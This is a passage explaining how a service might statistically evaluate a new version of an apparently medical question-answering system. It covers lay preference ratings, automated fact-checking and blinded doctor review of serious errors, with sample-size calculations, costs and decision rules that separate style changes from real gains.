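n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single comparison when the win rate is 50%, the square root is the standard deviation when it is 55%, and 0.05 is the difference between those rates. Detecting a win rate of 60% would take about 190 comparisons, and detecting one of 52% would take about 4,900.

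Eight hundred questions with one rater each are better than 267 questions with three raters each, because people who see the same two answers tend to agree, so each extra rater adds less information than a new question would. The service also has to wait for all 800 results. If it checked five times along the way and stopped at the first significant difference, it would report a difference between two identical versions about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

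Fact-checking software calculates the share of supported claims in every answer, and the service compares the two versions question by question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average over 800 questions has a margin of error of 1.4 points. Staff check a sample of the software's verdicts on each version, in case it makes more mistakes about one than the other.

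In the expert review, doctors read both versions' answers to 200 of the questions, chosen at random, without knowing which version produced which answer. They mark each answer that contains an error serious enough to harm someone. Style is less likely to influence them when they look for errors than when they say which answer they prefer, though a confident answer may still make them less careful. If each pair takes half an hour, the review takes 100 hours and costs $50,000 at $500 an hour. The lay ratings, at three minutes each and $15 an hour, cost $600.

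The service then applies the first of these rules that fits, using 95% confidence intervals:

1. The new version is *worse* if the whole interval for the change in serious errors is above zero.
2. It is a *real gain* if the whole interval for supported claims is above zero and the whole interval for serious errors is below zero.
3. It is a *style change* if the whole interval for the lay win rate is above 50%, and the other two intervals rule out an improvement large enough to matter.
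4. Otherwise the result is *undecided*.

Lay ratings play no part in the second rule, because an answer can become more accurate without becoming more popular. For the doctors' verdicts, let b be the number of questions on which only the old version made a serious error, and c the number on which only the new one did. The change is (c − b)/n, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

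The table shows two possible sets of results, with the confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Lay win rate of the new version | 58% (54.6 to 61.4) | 54% (50.5 to 57.5) |
| Supported claims, old and new | 88.0%, 88.3% | 88.0%, 91.2% |
| Change in points | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7) | +3.2 (+1.8 to +4.6) |
| Answers with a serious error, old and new | 30, 32 | 30, 14 |
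| Serious errors by one version only (b, c) | 10, 12 | 20, 4 |
| Change in points | +1.0 (−3.6 to +5.6) | −8.0 (−12.7 to −3.3) |
| Verdict | Style change | Real gain |

In the first set, lay raters clearly preferred the new version, but supported claims rose by at most 1.7 points and serious errors fell by at most 3.6, both below the thresholds. In the second set, both content measures improved, although the new version's lead among lay raters was only half as large. If the service were choosing between these two new versions to replace the old one and used lay ratings alone, it would wrongly choose the first.

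The service can still adopt the new version after a verdict of "style change". People may find its answers easier to follow, which is a good reason to adopt it as long as nobody advertises it as more accurate. But the interval for serious errors runs up to +5.6 points, so the new version could also be noticeably worse. A cautious service would ask the doctors to review more answers before switching.

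Now suppose serious errors fell from 30 to 24, with b = 15 and c = 9. The change is −3.0 points, with an interval from −7.8 to +1.8. That interval is compatible with both a worthwhile improvement and no improvement, so the result is undecided whatever the lay raters preferred. Following Trpin's advice, the service withholds judgement, keeps the old version for now and looks for the cheapest test that would settle it.

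The rule will often be inconclusive for modest improvements. If one version makes a serious error and the other doesn't on about 12% of questions, a 200-question test has about a 53% chance of detecting a true fall of 5 percentage points in the rate of serious errors. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 370 questions, which would add 85 hours of the doctors' time and $42,500.
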